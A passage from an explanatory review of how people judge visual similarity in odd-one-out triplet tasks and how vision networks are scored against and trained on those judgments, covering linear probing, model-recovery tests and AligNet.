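| Race | 100% | 86% | 100% |
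| Gender | 100% | 50% | 94% |
| Age | 99% | 53% | 70% |
| Urban or rural setting | 54% | 91% | 35% |
| Midday or evening | 59% | 82% | 49% |

People in the first group compared the faces, while those in the second relied heavily on the background. Telling both groups to judge only the person would probably have removed much of this disagreement.

For pictures of faces, objects and places, a person's own map predicted their answers best. Maps from others in the same group predicted better than maps from outsiders for faces and objects, but not reliably for places. It is less certain that people fall into distinct groups. The statistic that Colón and Rogers used to choose the number of groups can only compare solutions with two or more groups, so using it would split people into groups even if they differed only by degree.

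Careless answers also lower agreement. If attentive people would give the most common answer 72 percent of the time, and one answer in ten is a random click, the measured share falls to 68 percent. The supplement to *VICE*, by Muttenthaler and colleagues, describes catch trials for a set of food pictures, in which participants saw symbols such as plus and minus signs instead of food and were told to select the plus. The researchers excluded anyone who failed.

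Participants may also favor one position on the screen. For the first THINGS dataset, the researchers excluded workers with at least 200 trials who chose one of the three positions more than 40 percent of the time. An attentive worker should choose each position about a third of the time, because the pictures appear in random order. About 6 percent of attentive workers with exactly 200 trials would exceed 40 percent by chance, but almost none with a thousand trials would.

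When the order is random, a preference for one side makes the answers noisier but doesn't favor any particular object. The wood study tested for such a preference by swapping the left and right samples for two of the four people who judged each triplet. The researchers report that swapping changed the response for 61 triplets, or 5 percent. This figure probably counts only triplets where both people who saw one arrangement disagreed with both people who saw the other. It can't include every disagreement, since more than half the triplets had at least one dissenting answer. If this reading is right, chance alone would produce about 70 such cases among the 210 triplets with tied votes, so there is no sign that people favored a side.

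### What pooling assumes

Muttenthaler and colleagues give two possible justifications for combining many people's answers. Everyone may share the same mental representation of the items, or each item's representation may vary at random, both within a person and between people. The groups that Colón and Rogers found fit neither assumption well, because someone who compares backgrounds in one triplet is likely to do so in the next.

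The earlier example of the tomato shows what pooling can hide. Its similarity was 2.1 to milk, from food, and 1.8 to lipstick, from redness, while milk and lipstick had a similarity of zero. Suppose that Ann gives food a weight of 1.5 and redness a weight of 0.5, and Ben does the reverse. For Ann, tomato and milk have a similarity of 3.15 and tomato and lipstick only 0.9. For Ben, the values are 1.05 and 2.7. The exponential choice rule then gives these probabilities:

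| Odd one out | Ann | Ben | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Milk | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Tomato | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The pooled answers split almost evenly between lipstick and milk, so no single prediction can be right more than 51 percent of the time. But predicting lipstick for Ann and milk for Ben would be right 83 percent of the time.

Psychologists have tried to separate such viewpoints since the 1960s. In 1963, Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick proposed looking for a small number of typical patterns in people's similarity judgments and making a separate map for each. INDSCAL, which Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published in 1970, instead gives everyone the same map but lets each person stretch or shrink its dimensions. In terms of scalar products, the similarity of items i and j for person k is

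s_ij(k) = Σ_m w_km x_im x_jm,

where x_im is the position of item i on dimension m, and w_km is the weight that person k gives to that dimension. Ann and Ben fit this formula, with food and redness as the dimensions.

Differences between people also let the data determine the directions of a map's axes, whereas an ordinary map can be rotated freely. If Ann stretches the food axis and Ben stretches the redness axis, axes that mix food with redness cannot describe both of them.

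The weights a person gives to different dimensions don't always reflect how they see the items. In *Categorization of Natural Dynamic Audiovisual Scenes*, a few participants gave one of the three dimensions much more weight than most did. The researchers suggest that these participants may have understood the task differently or sorted all the scenes by one rule.

The older methods needed many judgments from each person. Higashi trained a neural network on thousands of people's judgments to estimate a new person's weights using 10 to 20 answers. In the same study, differences in weights were mostly enough to describe how people differed on faces. But when people rated how much they liked artworks, 28 percent leaned the opposite way from the population on a scale from abstract to figurative, which positive weights can't express. Such reversals matter less for similarity, since people can find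 two abstract paintings alike whether or not they like them.

The same approach works with odd-one-out judgments of sounds. *Modeling individual mental representations underlying similarity judgments* describes a model in which everyone shares one set of features but weights them differently. The paper applies the model to accents and finds that people's first language can shape how they perceive accents.

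Pooling ratings is still useful when people attend to different features. *MM-MDS*, a collection of similarity ratings for photographs, gives the example of teddy bears, which one person may compare by color, another by posture, and a third by whether they wear clothes. The combined ratings can reveal all of these features, so a pooled map is a good record of which features matter to a population.

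### Agreement in other similarity tasks

Triplets are a slow way to measure how similar one person finds a set of items. In the multi-arrangement task, people drag items within a circle on a screen so that similar ones lie close together. Each arrangement gives a distance for every pair of items in it at once. People then arrange smaller groups of items, which the program selects to add information about pairs it has measured poorly.

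In *Characterizing the semantic and form-based similarity spaces of the mental lexicon* (Ansteeg, Leoné and Dijkstra, 2022), participants did this task with 70 Dutch nouns, arranging them by meaning, by sound and by spelling in three separate 50-minute sessions. The group's average distances were stable for all three criteria but left out much of what was particular to each participant. Participants agreed less, both with each other and with themselves, about sound and spelling than about meaning. Some of the disagreement came from participants who misunderstood the instructions or arranged the words by the wrong criterion, and the researchers excluded 10 of the original 73 for these reasons.

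A group average can be stable even when its members hardly agree, because individual differences and errors cancel out. If the distances of any two people correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n people should correlate at

nr / [1 + (n − 1)r].

If individuals' judgments correlate at only 0.2, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that the averages of two groups of 55 people will correlate at 0.93. A reliable average therefore doesn't show that individuals see the items alike.

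One person's arrangements can be quite noisy. In data that Higashi analyzed, 1,682 people each arranged 20 faces many times. Distances from half of a person's arrangements correlated with those from the other half at only 0.31. The group's average distances predicted a person's new arrangements about as well, at 0.295, and a model with separate weights for each person reached 0.338. The individual differences were real but small compared with the noise.

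Different tasks can also reliably measure different things. For *What does perceived similarity measure?*, Hebart and colleagues gave each of eight tasks to 100 online participants. The tasks included rating pairs, sorting items into piles, arranging them on a screen, and choosing the odd one out. Two others measured how quickly participants found an image or decided whether two images were the same.

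The photographs of natural objects came from THINGS, according to *The similarity of similarity*, an earlier abstract of the same project by Styrnal, Stoinski and colleagues. For these photographs, the tasks fell into three groups. Speeded tasks mainly captured visual features, sorting tasks mainly captured meaning, and choice tasks, which include odd-one-out judgments, captured both. This makes triplets useful for a general map of objects, but it may also lower agreement, since one person can choose by appearance and another by meaning. The tasks differed less for abstract shapes, perhaps because such shapes have little meaning for people to compare.

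## Scoring vision networks against human odd-one-out choices

Vision networks learn from photographs to perform tasks such as naming objects or matching pictures with captions. The THINGS judgments let researchers test whether these networks also group objects the way people do. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues scored more than 70 networks on these judgments, an approach that later work followed. The best networks came within about six percentage points of the noise ceiling, but only after the researchers adjusted them to fit human answers. Later studies found that such a score is weak evidence about which network represents objects most like people do, and that a network can make the same choices as people for different reasons.

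### Scores without adjustment

Muttenthaler and colleagues used the first 1.46 million THINGS judgments, which have a noise ceiling of 67.2 percent. They began by scoring networks zero-shot, using each network's representations unchanged and measuring similarity by cosine.

The researchers had to choose which of a network's many layers to compare with people, and the last layers matched people best. For networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled with 1,000 categories, they tried both the final layer, which holds a score for each category, and the one before it, and reported the better result. The table shows six of the networks. ImageNet accuracy is how often a network names the right category. The last two columns give odd-one-out accuracy, where guessing would score 33 percent.

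| Network | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Zero-shot | After linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet labels | 71.6% | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 75.1% | 37.0% | 51.4% |
| SimCLR | ImageNet photographs without labels | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images with captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
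| ViT-G/14 | About 3 billion images in 30,000 categories | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

Networks that were better at recognizing objects were hardly any better at matching human choices. Across all networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.10. AlexNet is far worse than ViT-L/16 at recognizing objects, yet it matched people's choices much more often.

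The triplet format itself doesn't explain the weak correlation. The researchers built 50,000 other triplets from labeled photographs, each with two images from one broad category, such as vehicles, and one from another. These triplets have a correct answer, and accuracy on them had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy. Better classifiers therefore tend to be better at finding the odd one out when category determines it. People judging THINGS objects also use many other properties, and the three objects often belong to three different categories.

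### What linear probing does

A network might contain the properties that people use but give them different weights. Linear probing tests this by learning a table of weights, W, that transforms every representation before the comparison. The similarity of images i and j becomes

s_ij = (W x_i) · (W x_j),

where x_i and x_j are the original representations and the dot stands for the dot product.

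Suppose a network encodes each image with two numbers, one for redness and one for how much it looks like an animal. A red parrot is (3, 1), a fire truck (3, 0) and a sparrow (0, 1). If W multiplies redness by 0.5 and the animal number by 3, the similarities change as follows:

| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot and fire truck | 9 | 2.25 |
| Parrot and sparrow | 1 | 9 |
| Fire truck and sparrow | 0 | 0 |

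The network's odd one out changes from the sparrow to the fire truck, although the network has learned nothing new about any of the images. This W only reweights each number, much like the attention weights in Nosofsky's model. A full W can also make each new number a weighted sum of all the old ones.

The researchers chose the W that minimized

−(1/n) Σ_t log P_t + λ Σ w²,

where P_t is again the probability of the human answer to triplet t, n is the number of triplets, and w stands for each weight in W. The penalty on large weights is needed because W can be huge. VGG-16 has 4,096 numbers per image, so its W has 16.8 million weights.

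To check that W had not memorized the answers, they trained it on two thirds of the objects and tested it on the remaining third. They could use only triplets whose three objects all fell in the same set. That left about 433,000 judgments for training, or (2/3)³ ≈ 30 percent of the total, and 54,000 for testing, or (1/3)³ ≈ 4 percent. The accuracies after probing are therefore for objects that were not used to fit W.

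Probing raised the scores of all six networks in the table, but by very different amounts. CLIP gained 14 points and VGG-16 gained less than 4, which reversed their order, so which of the two matches human choices better depends on whether the researcher allows probing. ViT-G/14 scored 61.2 percent, achieving 82 percent of the possible improvement over guessing. VICE reached about 64 percent, but it can't make predictions for objects that people haven't judged.

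### Training matters more than architecture or size

To isolate the effect of the training objective, the quantity that training optimizes, the researchers compared versions of one network architecture, ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs. Their ImageNet accuracies were all between 76.9 and 78.2 percent, but their zero-shot odd-one-out accuracies ranged from 45.8 percent, for a version trained to be slightly unsure of every label, to 52.8 percent, for one that compared images and categories by cosine similarity.

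The objective also mattered for networks trained without labels. The methods compared here all teach a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph. Contrastive methods also push the representations of different photographs apart. Two contrastive networks, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, scored 47 to 48 percent zero-shot. Two noncontrastive ones, SwAV and Barlow Twins, scored about 42 percent, although they classified ImageNet images more accurately. The gap was still about 5 points after probing. Perhaps learning to tell images apart helps a network find the odd one out.

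Architecture made little difference among 16 networks trained with the same objective. Inception-V1 and NASNet-Large, for example, had ImageNet accuracies of 73.6 and 80.8 percent but zero-shot odd-one-out accuracies of 50.4 and 51.7 percent. Network size, measured by number of parameters, also showed no relationship with odd-one-out accuracy.

Zero-shot scores from different studies are hard to compare, even for networks with the same name. Avitan and Golan also tested NASNet-Large and got a zero-shot accuracy of only 38.0 percent, nearly 14 points lower. But they used dot products instead of cosine similarity, always took the layer before the category scores, and probably had a different trained copy of the network.

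After probing, scores varied most with the training data. Networks trained on captioned images, along with ViT-G/14, scored between 60 and 61.5 percent, while those trained on ImageNet mostly scored between 48 and 57 percent. Captions alone can't explain this advantage, since ViT-G/14 was trained on category labels. The variety of the images may matter more, but variety helps only up to a point, since caption datasets ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images gave similar results. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that more data alone was unlikely to close the remaining gap.

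Results from more recent networks support this prediction. Avitan and Golan included SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, two image-and-text networks from 2025, and fitted them to the larger THINGS dataset. After probing, the two networks scored 61.2 and 61.0 percent, no better than the best networks of the earlier study. A linear transformation may be too simple to reach the ceiling, or the networks may lack some of the information that people use, and these scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

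### Where networks and people disagree

An overall score doesn't show which objects cause the disagreement. To find out, Muttenthaler and colleagues kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. They then assigned each triplet to the one of VICE's 45 dimensions where the two objects people kept together had the highest combined coordinates. If people paired a crown with a throne, for example, the triplet would probably go to the dimension for royal objects.

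Networks matched people well on food and animals but poorly on royal and sports-related objects. These were also the concepts on which networks trained on ImageNet fell furthest behind ViT-G/14 and the networks trained with captions. A tennis racket and a swimming cap look little alike, so pairing them requires knowledge of what people do with them. Caption data may contain more of this knowledge than ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

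Without probing, the networks ranked differently from one concept to the next. For vehicles, the ResNets trained with the cosine objective were the best and the caption-trained networks were among the worst. After probing, ViT-G/14 and the caption-trained networks led on almost every concept. Exceptions included outdoor objects and powdery substances.

The researchers also examined triplets on which VICE predicts that people hardly disagree. In zero-shot scoring, most kinds of network trained on ImageNet still got between 10 and 30 percent of these wrong, and these errors can't be explained by disagreement among people. The CLIP networks and ViT-G/14 got almost none wrong. The CLIP network in the table still scored below VGG-16 overall, so nearly all its errors must have been on triplets where people are less certain. Two networks with similar scores can therefore differ greatly in how serious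 their mistakes are.

### Can a score identify the right network?

Researchers often treat the highest-scoring network as the best model of how people represent objects. This assumes that if one of the candidate networks had produced the odd-one-out choices, it would score highest. Avitan and Golan tested this assumption with model recovery, in which networks generate the data, so the researchers know which network should score highest.

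Researchers first used linear probing to fit 20 networks to 4.5 million THINGS judgments. A CLIP version of ResNet-50 scored highest at 59.6 percent, followed by a version of ViT-L/16 at 59.3 percent. The two networks have different architectures and learned from different data, but their scores were too close to say which was better.

The researchers then used each fitted network to simulate the human participants. A network that always gave its most probable answer would be much more predictable than people are, so the researchers divided every similarity in the choice rule by a temperature, T. A higher T makes the answers more random. For each network, they chose the T at which always predicting its most probable answer would be right 67.8 percent of the time, the human noise ceiling they had measured.

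In each simulation, one fitted network, the generator, produced answers to new random triplets. All 20 networks, including the generator, then started again from their original representations. Each learned a new W from the simulated answers and predicted further answers about images it had not seen in training. The comparison succeeded if the generator had the highest accuracy. The researchers ran 30 simulations with each network as the generator, for a total of 600 at each of 18 dataset sizes, from 50 to 4.2 million training triplets.

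The comparison identified the right network less than 20 percent of the time with thousands of triplets, less than 50 percent with 100,000, and less than 80 percent with 4.2 million. Picking a network at random would succeed 5 percent of the time.

Adding ten more networks, most of them trained on images and text, lowered the best result to about 70 percent. Even the winner's general type was not reliably correct. Its training objective was in the correct class (labels, images alone, or images with text) 73.7 percent of the time. Its architecture was the correct type (convolutional or transformer) 70.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

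In a common error, the CLIP version of ResNet-50 ranked first on data that other networks had generated. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data. Recovery did not improve when the researchers reduced every representation to 500 numbers to remove any unfair advantage that networks with longer representations might have had from having more weights to adjust.

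### Why the wrong network wins

A network could do worse than a rival at predicting its own answers because the generator combined the network's original representations with a W learned from 4.5 million human judgments. In the comparison, the network started with only the original representations, and W had to be learned again from noisy answers. If W had changed the representations a great deal, a rival's representations might have started closer to the transformed ones.

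Avitan and Golan measured this change as 1 minus the correlation between image distances before and after fitting, so 0 means no change. The change was 0.17 for the CLIP version of ResNet-50, which often wrongly scored best, and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2, which often failed to score best on data generated from it.

The researchers then used a regression to predict a generator's lead over a given rival. The lead fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of the generator's own shift, and grew by about half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of the rival's.

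The other cause they found was the effective dimensionality of the generator's representations after fitting,

ED = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance of the images along dimension i. Three dimensions with equal variance give an ED of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along a single dimension. After fitting, the ED was 16 for the CLIP version of ResNet-50 and 218 for EfficientNet-B7. Generators with a higher ED were harder to identify, probably because a network with many important dimensions has more to relearn from the same number of answers.

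The evidence is stronger for the shift than for ED. When the researchers replaced ED with another measure of dimensionality, the effect of dimensionality was no longer statistically reliable, but the effect of the shift remained. Both results come from comparing only 20 networks, so other properties that vary with the shift could also contribute.

Fitting also made the networks more alike, since it moved all their representations toward those of VICE. In the simulations, the method therefore had to distinguish networks that already approximated the same human answers. This is hard, but researchers face the same difficulty when they compare networks on real data after linear probing.

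### The trade-off between fit and identifiability

Restricting W, the transformation applied to a network's representations, makes networks easier to tell apart. In the extreme case, no representations are transformed, either to generate the answers or to predict them. The network that generated the answers then always predicts the most probable ones, so no other network can score higher if there are enough test triplets.

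The drawback is lower accuracy on human choices. Avitan and Golan scored the 20 networks on the THINGS judgments with four levels of freedom. The second column gives the number of weights for a representation of 2,048 numbers.

| Transformation allowed | Weights | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0 | 43.2% | 36.9% | 53.7% |
| One weight for each number | 2,048 | 49.4% | 39.9% | 55.8% |
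| 30 weighted sums of the numbers | 61,440 | 55.7% | 51.2% | 59.4% |
| Full W | 4.2 million | 55.5% | 50.7% | 59.6% |

As the average rises, the gap between the best and worst networks shrinks from 17 points to 9. A full W has about 68 times as many weights as the 30 weighted sums but predicts human choices no better on average. In the simulations, allowing more freedom generally improved predictions but made identification of the generator less accurate.

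Linear probing can still be useful despite these findings, because a low zero-shot score might mean only that a network's features are weighted wrongly. Zero-shot scoring assumes that a network should weight its features exactly as people do when they compare objects, but training doesn't reward this. A network that has to distinguish many breeds of dog may devote much of its representation to fur and ears, even if it also contains the information needed to group animals, tools and food. People also weight features differently from one another, so no single set of weights could match everyone.

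The best evidence that probing captures something about human similarity beyond the THINGS objects and the triplet task comes from two existing datasets, one of 118 photographs and the other of 144. For each dataset, 20 people had arranged the photographs on a screen by similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues applied each W they had learned from THINGS to the networks' representations of these photographs. The transformed representations matched the arrangements substantially better than the original ones did, although the fitting had used none of the arrangement data.

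Linear probing is a good way to test whether a network contains the information needed to predict human choices, but it is a poor test of which network organizes that information as people do. ViT-G/14 and the caption-trained networks outperform ImageNet networks, which is evidence that they contain more of this information. The leading networks differ by only about a point, which is too little to show which of them organizes it most like people do.

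Real comparisons are also harder than the simulations because the human mind isn't among the candidates. If a method often fails to identify the right network from a list that includes it, there is little reason to trust the method to find the closest match when the right answer is missing. But the figure of 80 percent applies only to these 20 networks. Comparisons could be more reliable between two very different networks and less reliable among many similar ones.

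Avitan and Golan suggest choosing triplets on which the networks disagree instead of picking them at random. If two networks give the same answer to 90 percent of random triplets, only the other 10 percent help to distinguish them, so a set of only those triplets would be about ten times as informative per answer. They also suggest limiting W, for example by using what researchers know about differences between people, or training networks to need less adjustment.

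### The same choice for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner and colleagues investigated what a network's choices depend on. They computed VGG-16's odd-one-out choices for 20 million random triplets drawn from 24,102 THINGS photographs, 13 for each object. They then ran VICE on these choices and, separately, on the 4.7 million human judgments.

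The method found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people, but the similarities computed from the two sets correlated at only 0.55. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each one was mainly about meaning, appearance or both. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, while many of the network's concerned appearance or both. Four other networks showed the same bias toward appearance, though it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

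The researchers highlighted the parts of an image that raised its score on a dimension, and generated new images designed to score as high as possible. The results of both tests mostly fit the dimensions' labels. Differences appeared only when the researchers matched the network's dimensions with human ones. The closest pairs correlated at up to 0.80, but even these could differ. On an animal-related dimension, animals scored high throughout in the human version, but in the network's version some animals scored low, while cages and mesh scored high. A dimension that seemed to be about string also included other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

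A network with such a dimension can agree with people for the wrong reason. To measure what a choice depends on, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probability of the choice. Take an invented triplet of a caged hamster, a caged parrot and a teapot, with only two dimensions, "animal" and "wire mesh." The teapot scores 0 on both. Each animal has these coordinates:

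| Dimension | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Wire mesh | 0.3 | 1.5 |

In both cases, the similarity of the hamster and the parrot is 1.5² + 0.3² = 2.34, and the other two similarities are zero. The choice rule therefore gives identical probabilities for people and the network, until one of the dimensions or the third item changes:

| Probability of leaving out the third item | People | Network |
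|---|---|---|
| Teapot, both dimensions | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Teapot, without "animal" | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Teapot, without "wire mesh" | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Empty wire basket instead of the teapot | 0.83 | 0.35 |

In the last row, the basket scores 0 for "animal" but matches the two animals on "wire mesh." People still pick it as the odd one out, but the network now chooses almost at random. Random triplets rarely combine caged animals with wire baskets, so an accuracy score would hardly reveal the difference.

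The researchers repeated the removal test on 10 million real triplets and found the most relevant dimension for each. For people, this was usually a dimension of meaning, while for VGG-16 it was more often one of appearance or a mixture of the two. They report that in "a sizable fraction" of cases, the network and people made the same choice although different dimensions mattered most.

The analysis only infers these reasons from choices. VICE summarizes the network's 4,096 numbers, and another method might divide the same similarities into different dimensions, as it did for the human judgments. The line between meaning and appearance is also less clear than the ratings suggest, because a human dimension that raters call "animal" may partly reflect fur, eyes and legs. The example of the cages and mesh is stronger evidence than the labels, because it shows particular images on which the two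 sets of dimensions disagree.

### Dimensions that networks share

If each network has some dimensions of its own, its match with human choices might come mainly from the dimensions it shares with other networks. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this on 162 networks in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. For each network, they computed the similarities among 22,248 THINGS photographs and factorized those similarities into 50 nonnegative dimensions.

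To measure how widely networks share a dimension, they paired the dimensions of every two networks one to one, so that the pairs matched as closely as possible. The universality of dimension k in network m is

u(m, k) = average over all other networks m′ of cos²(w_mk, w_m′k′),

where w_mk lists the values of all the images on dimension k, and k′ is its partner in network m′. The researchers then corrected for the match expected by chance, which put unrelated dimensions near 0 and identical ones at 1. The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. Even the most universal ones were therefore far from identical across networks, although repeated analyses of the same network also reached only about 0.84.

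Online raters looked at the top images for 1,059 of these dimensions. They found no clear pattern in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 percent reflected meaning, alone or together with appearance.

Networks with more universal dimensions matched human odd-one-out choices more often, with a correlation of 0.76. This correlation doesn't show which dimensions are responsible, so the researchers split each network's dimensions at the median universality and used each half separately to predict the choices. The more universal half was right 42 percent of the time on average and the less universal half 37 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. So the less universal dimensions also helped predict human choices, though not as well.

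Removing a less universal dimension typically damaged the description of its own network's similarities about as much as removing a universal one. At least some of the less universal dimensions therefore seem to describe real features of a network that have little to do with how people compare objects, rather than noise from the factorization. Noise would also be hard to find in other networks and would predict human choices poorly, so those two findings alone could not rule it out.

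This could help explain why linear probing raises scores and makes networks more alike. If W strengthens the shared dimensions and weakens the peculiar ones, both effects should follow. Neither study tested this directly, but researchers could by checking which dimensions W strengthens in each network.

What makes a network's dimensions universal remains unclear. Among 64 networks trained on ImageNet labels, architecture type had no statistically reliable effect, and neither size nor ImageNet accuracy predicted universality. The training task did matter among ResNet-50 networks that each learned a different visual task, and object and scene recognition produced the most universal dimensions. But the dimensions of networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21K were no more universal than those of matched networks trained on the usual 1,000 categories. Broader training data did improve the match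 with people after probing, so universality can't fully explain the scores.

Engineers built nearly all the networks in this study for tasks that people find useful, often with labels or captions that people wrote, so some of what the networks share may come from human categories rather than the visual world itself. However, the match with human choices persisted after Mahner and colleagues accounted for how closely a network's dimensions followed object categories. They also examined nine networks further trained on human similarity judgments. This training made the dimensions more universal in eight of them.

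## Training vision models on human-like triplets in AligNet

AligNet changes a vision network itself by training it further on ten million triplets, whereas linear probing adjusts only the finished network's output. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues developed it in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) because vision networks capture similarities between closely related things, such as dog breeds, better than broader similarities, such as that between a dog and a fish. Google DeepMind (2025), which employs several of the researchers, gives the example of a system that recognizes hundreds of car models but fails to capture that cars and airplanes are both large metal vehicles.

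A separate teacher network, rather than people, labeled all ten million triplets. The researchers had first adjusted it to fit the human judgments in THINGS. The trained networks matched people's choices much more often and usually became better at classifying images, though much of the improvement in classification didn't depend on the human judgments.

### From human answers to ten million labels

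The teacher is a version of SigLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The researchers transformed its representation x of each image into

x′ = Wx + b,

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. They fitted both to THINGS, much as in linear probing, but not to people's individual answers. They first used VICE to estimate how probable each of the three answers to a triplet was, then looked for the W and b that best reproduced these probabilities. A penalty kept W close to a transformation that stretches every number equally, so that images SigLIP already represented as close neighbors mostly stayed close. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.24 to 61.7 percent, with a noise ceiling of 66.67 percent.

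The next step was to sort the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet into 500 clusters of images that the teacher represented as similar. Each new triplet combined two images from one cluster with one from another. These triplets usually contain a fairly clear pair, unlike three images picked at random, which would nearly always come from three different categories. Applying the standard choice rule to the teacher's similarities then gave a probability for each of the three possible pairs.

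Finally, the researchers trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities by minimizing

(1/B) Σ_s Σ_k p_sk log(p_sk / q_sk) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖².

B is the number of triplets processed together, and k runs over the three pairs in triplet s. The teacher assigns pair k the probability p_sk of being the most similar, and the student assigns it q_sk. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The second term penalizes the student's weights, θ, for moving away from their original values, θ₀, which helps preserve what the student had already learned.

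One of the original networks represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, color or background. Suppose the teacher sees a lizard, a dog and a fern, and gives a probability of 0.80 to the lizard and the dog, 0.15 to the lizard and the fern, and 0.05 to the dog and the fern. The table shows the first term of the loss for four possible students:

| Student | Lizard and dog | Lizard and fern | Dog and fern | Loss |
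|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled by color | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Undecided | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Too certain | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Same as the teacher | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |

The third student picks the same odd one out as the teacher but still has a loss of 0.32 because it assigns that choice too high a probability. If the label were just "fern," training would instead push that probability toward 1.

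Human answers influence the students only through W and b. This lets the researchers train on far more varied photographs than the 1,854 that people judged, but the students also learn the teacher's mistakes.

### The Levels dataset

Because the teacher was fitted to THINGS, the researchers needed new human judgments to test the students. According to Born's *Data Repository for the "Levels" dataset*, they collected Levels to check whether the synthetic judgments corresponded to real ones. For Levels, 473 people each picked the odd one out in 330 triplets of ImageNet photographs, and five people judged each triplet.

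There are three types of triplet. Broad-category triplets show three different kinds of thing, such as a dog, a teapot and a boat. Within-category triplets show three examples of one kind, such as three teapots. Category-boundary triplets show two of one kind and one of another, such as two teapots and a boat. The researchers sampled evenly from 717 groups of categories so that ImageNet's many dog breeds would not dominate.

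To measure reliability, they left out one person at a time, as Avitan and Golan did for THINGS. That person's answer matched the majority of the other four 61.92 percent of the time for broad categories, 65.92 percent within categories and 89.21 percent at category boundaries. Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) suggest in an early report on the data, *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments*, that people use more individual strategies when no category boundary separates the images. The instructions may have contributed, because they let people choose by either appearance or meaning.

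### Scores before and after training

The seven students share a general architecture, the vision transformer (ViT), but their original training differed. Three were ImageNet classifiers of different sizes, and two, DINOv1 and DINOv2, had learned from images alone. CapPa had learned to write captions, and a smaller SigLIP had learned to match images with text. The supplement to the preprint, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, reports how often each student matched the majority answer in Levels:

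| Kind of triplet | Before training | After training | One person against the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 35.45–57.38% | 65.70–68.60% | 61.92% |
| Within a category | 40.75–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 65.92% |
| Category boundary | 70.37–93.67% | 93.09–94.24% | 89.21% |

For broad categories, the main paper reports slightly narrower ranges, from 36.09 to 57.38 percent before training and from 65.70 to 68.56 percent after. These ranges exclude ViT-L, the largest classifier, which had the lowest score before training and the highest after.

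The improvement within categories was smaller. DINOv1, the best student on these comparisons, scored 62.92 percent both before and after alignment. Even a small improvement is surprising, because the THINGS judgments give no direct information about how people compare three teapots.

The students also improved on a different task, matching the on-screen arrangements of 118 photographs that had been used to test linear probing. For ViT-B, the medium-sized classifier, the correlation rose from 0.056 to 0.748. The gain on Levels therefore doesn't depend only on the triplet format.

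### Why a model can score above human agreement

After training, every student model scored above the human reliability figure on broad-category and boundary triplets. But the two figures measure different things. A student model's score is how often it matches the majority of five people, while the human figure is how often one person matches the majority of the other four.

Suppose that on every triplet, each person independently picks one item with probability 0.7, another with probability 0.3, and never the third. A model that always predicts the more popular item would get these results, if a tie counts as half a match:

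| Comparison | Match |
|---|---|
| Model against one person's answer | 70% |
| One person against the majority of the other four | 61% |
| Model against the majority of all five | 84% |

The model scores 22 points above the human figure because a majority label removes most of the variation between individuals, while the human comparison still relies on one person's answer, which varies.

A student that scores 68 percent therefore predicts the majority answer more often than a randomly chosen person matches the rest of the group. This doesn't show that the student's representations are more human than a person's, or that a person who disagrees with the majority has necessarily made a mistake. The score is also still below the highest possible one, which is 84 percent in this example. Within categories, the best student is 3 points below the human figure but may be much further below the highest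 possible score.

A fairer test would compare both the model and the left-out person with the majority choice of the same four people. In the example, the model would still match more often, 78 percent of the time compared with 61 percent for the person.

### Uncertainty and response times

People take longer over some triplets than others. The median response time in Levels was 2.04 seconds at category boundaries, 3.07 seconds within categories and 3.25 seconds for broad categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues used response time as a measure of human uncertainty and compared it with the entropy of the model's probabilities,

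H = −Σ_k q_k log q_k.

In the lizard example, the entropy is 1.10 for the undecided student, 0.61 for the one that matches the teacher and 0.11 for the one that is too certain.

Before training, entropy was almost unrelated to response times for broad categories, with correlations between −0.014 and 0.184. The main paper reports correlations of 0.479 to 0.506 after training, but the supplement gives values close to 0.4 for broad categories and close to 0.5 at category boundaries, so the higher range may belong to the boundary triplets.

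AligNet's training used no response times, so the match suggests that individuals tend to respond more slowly to triplets on which people disagree. The human data support this only moderately, since disagreement among the five people correlated with response time at 0.325 for broad categories, 0.364 within categories and 0.443 at boundaries.

### Effects on other tasks

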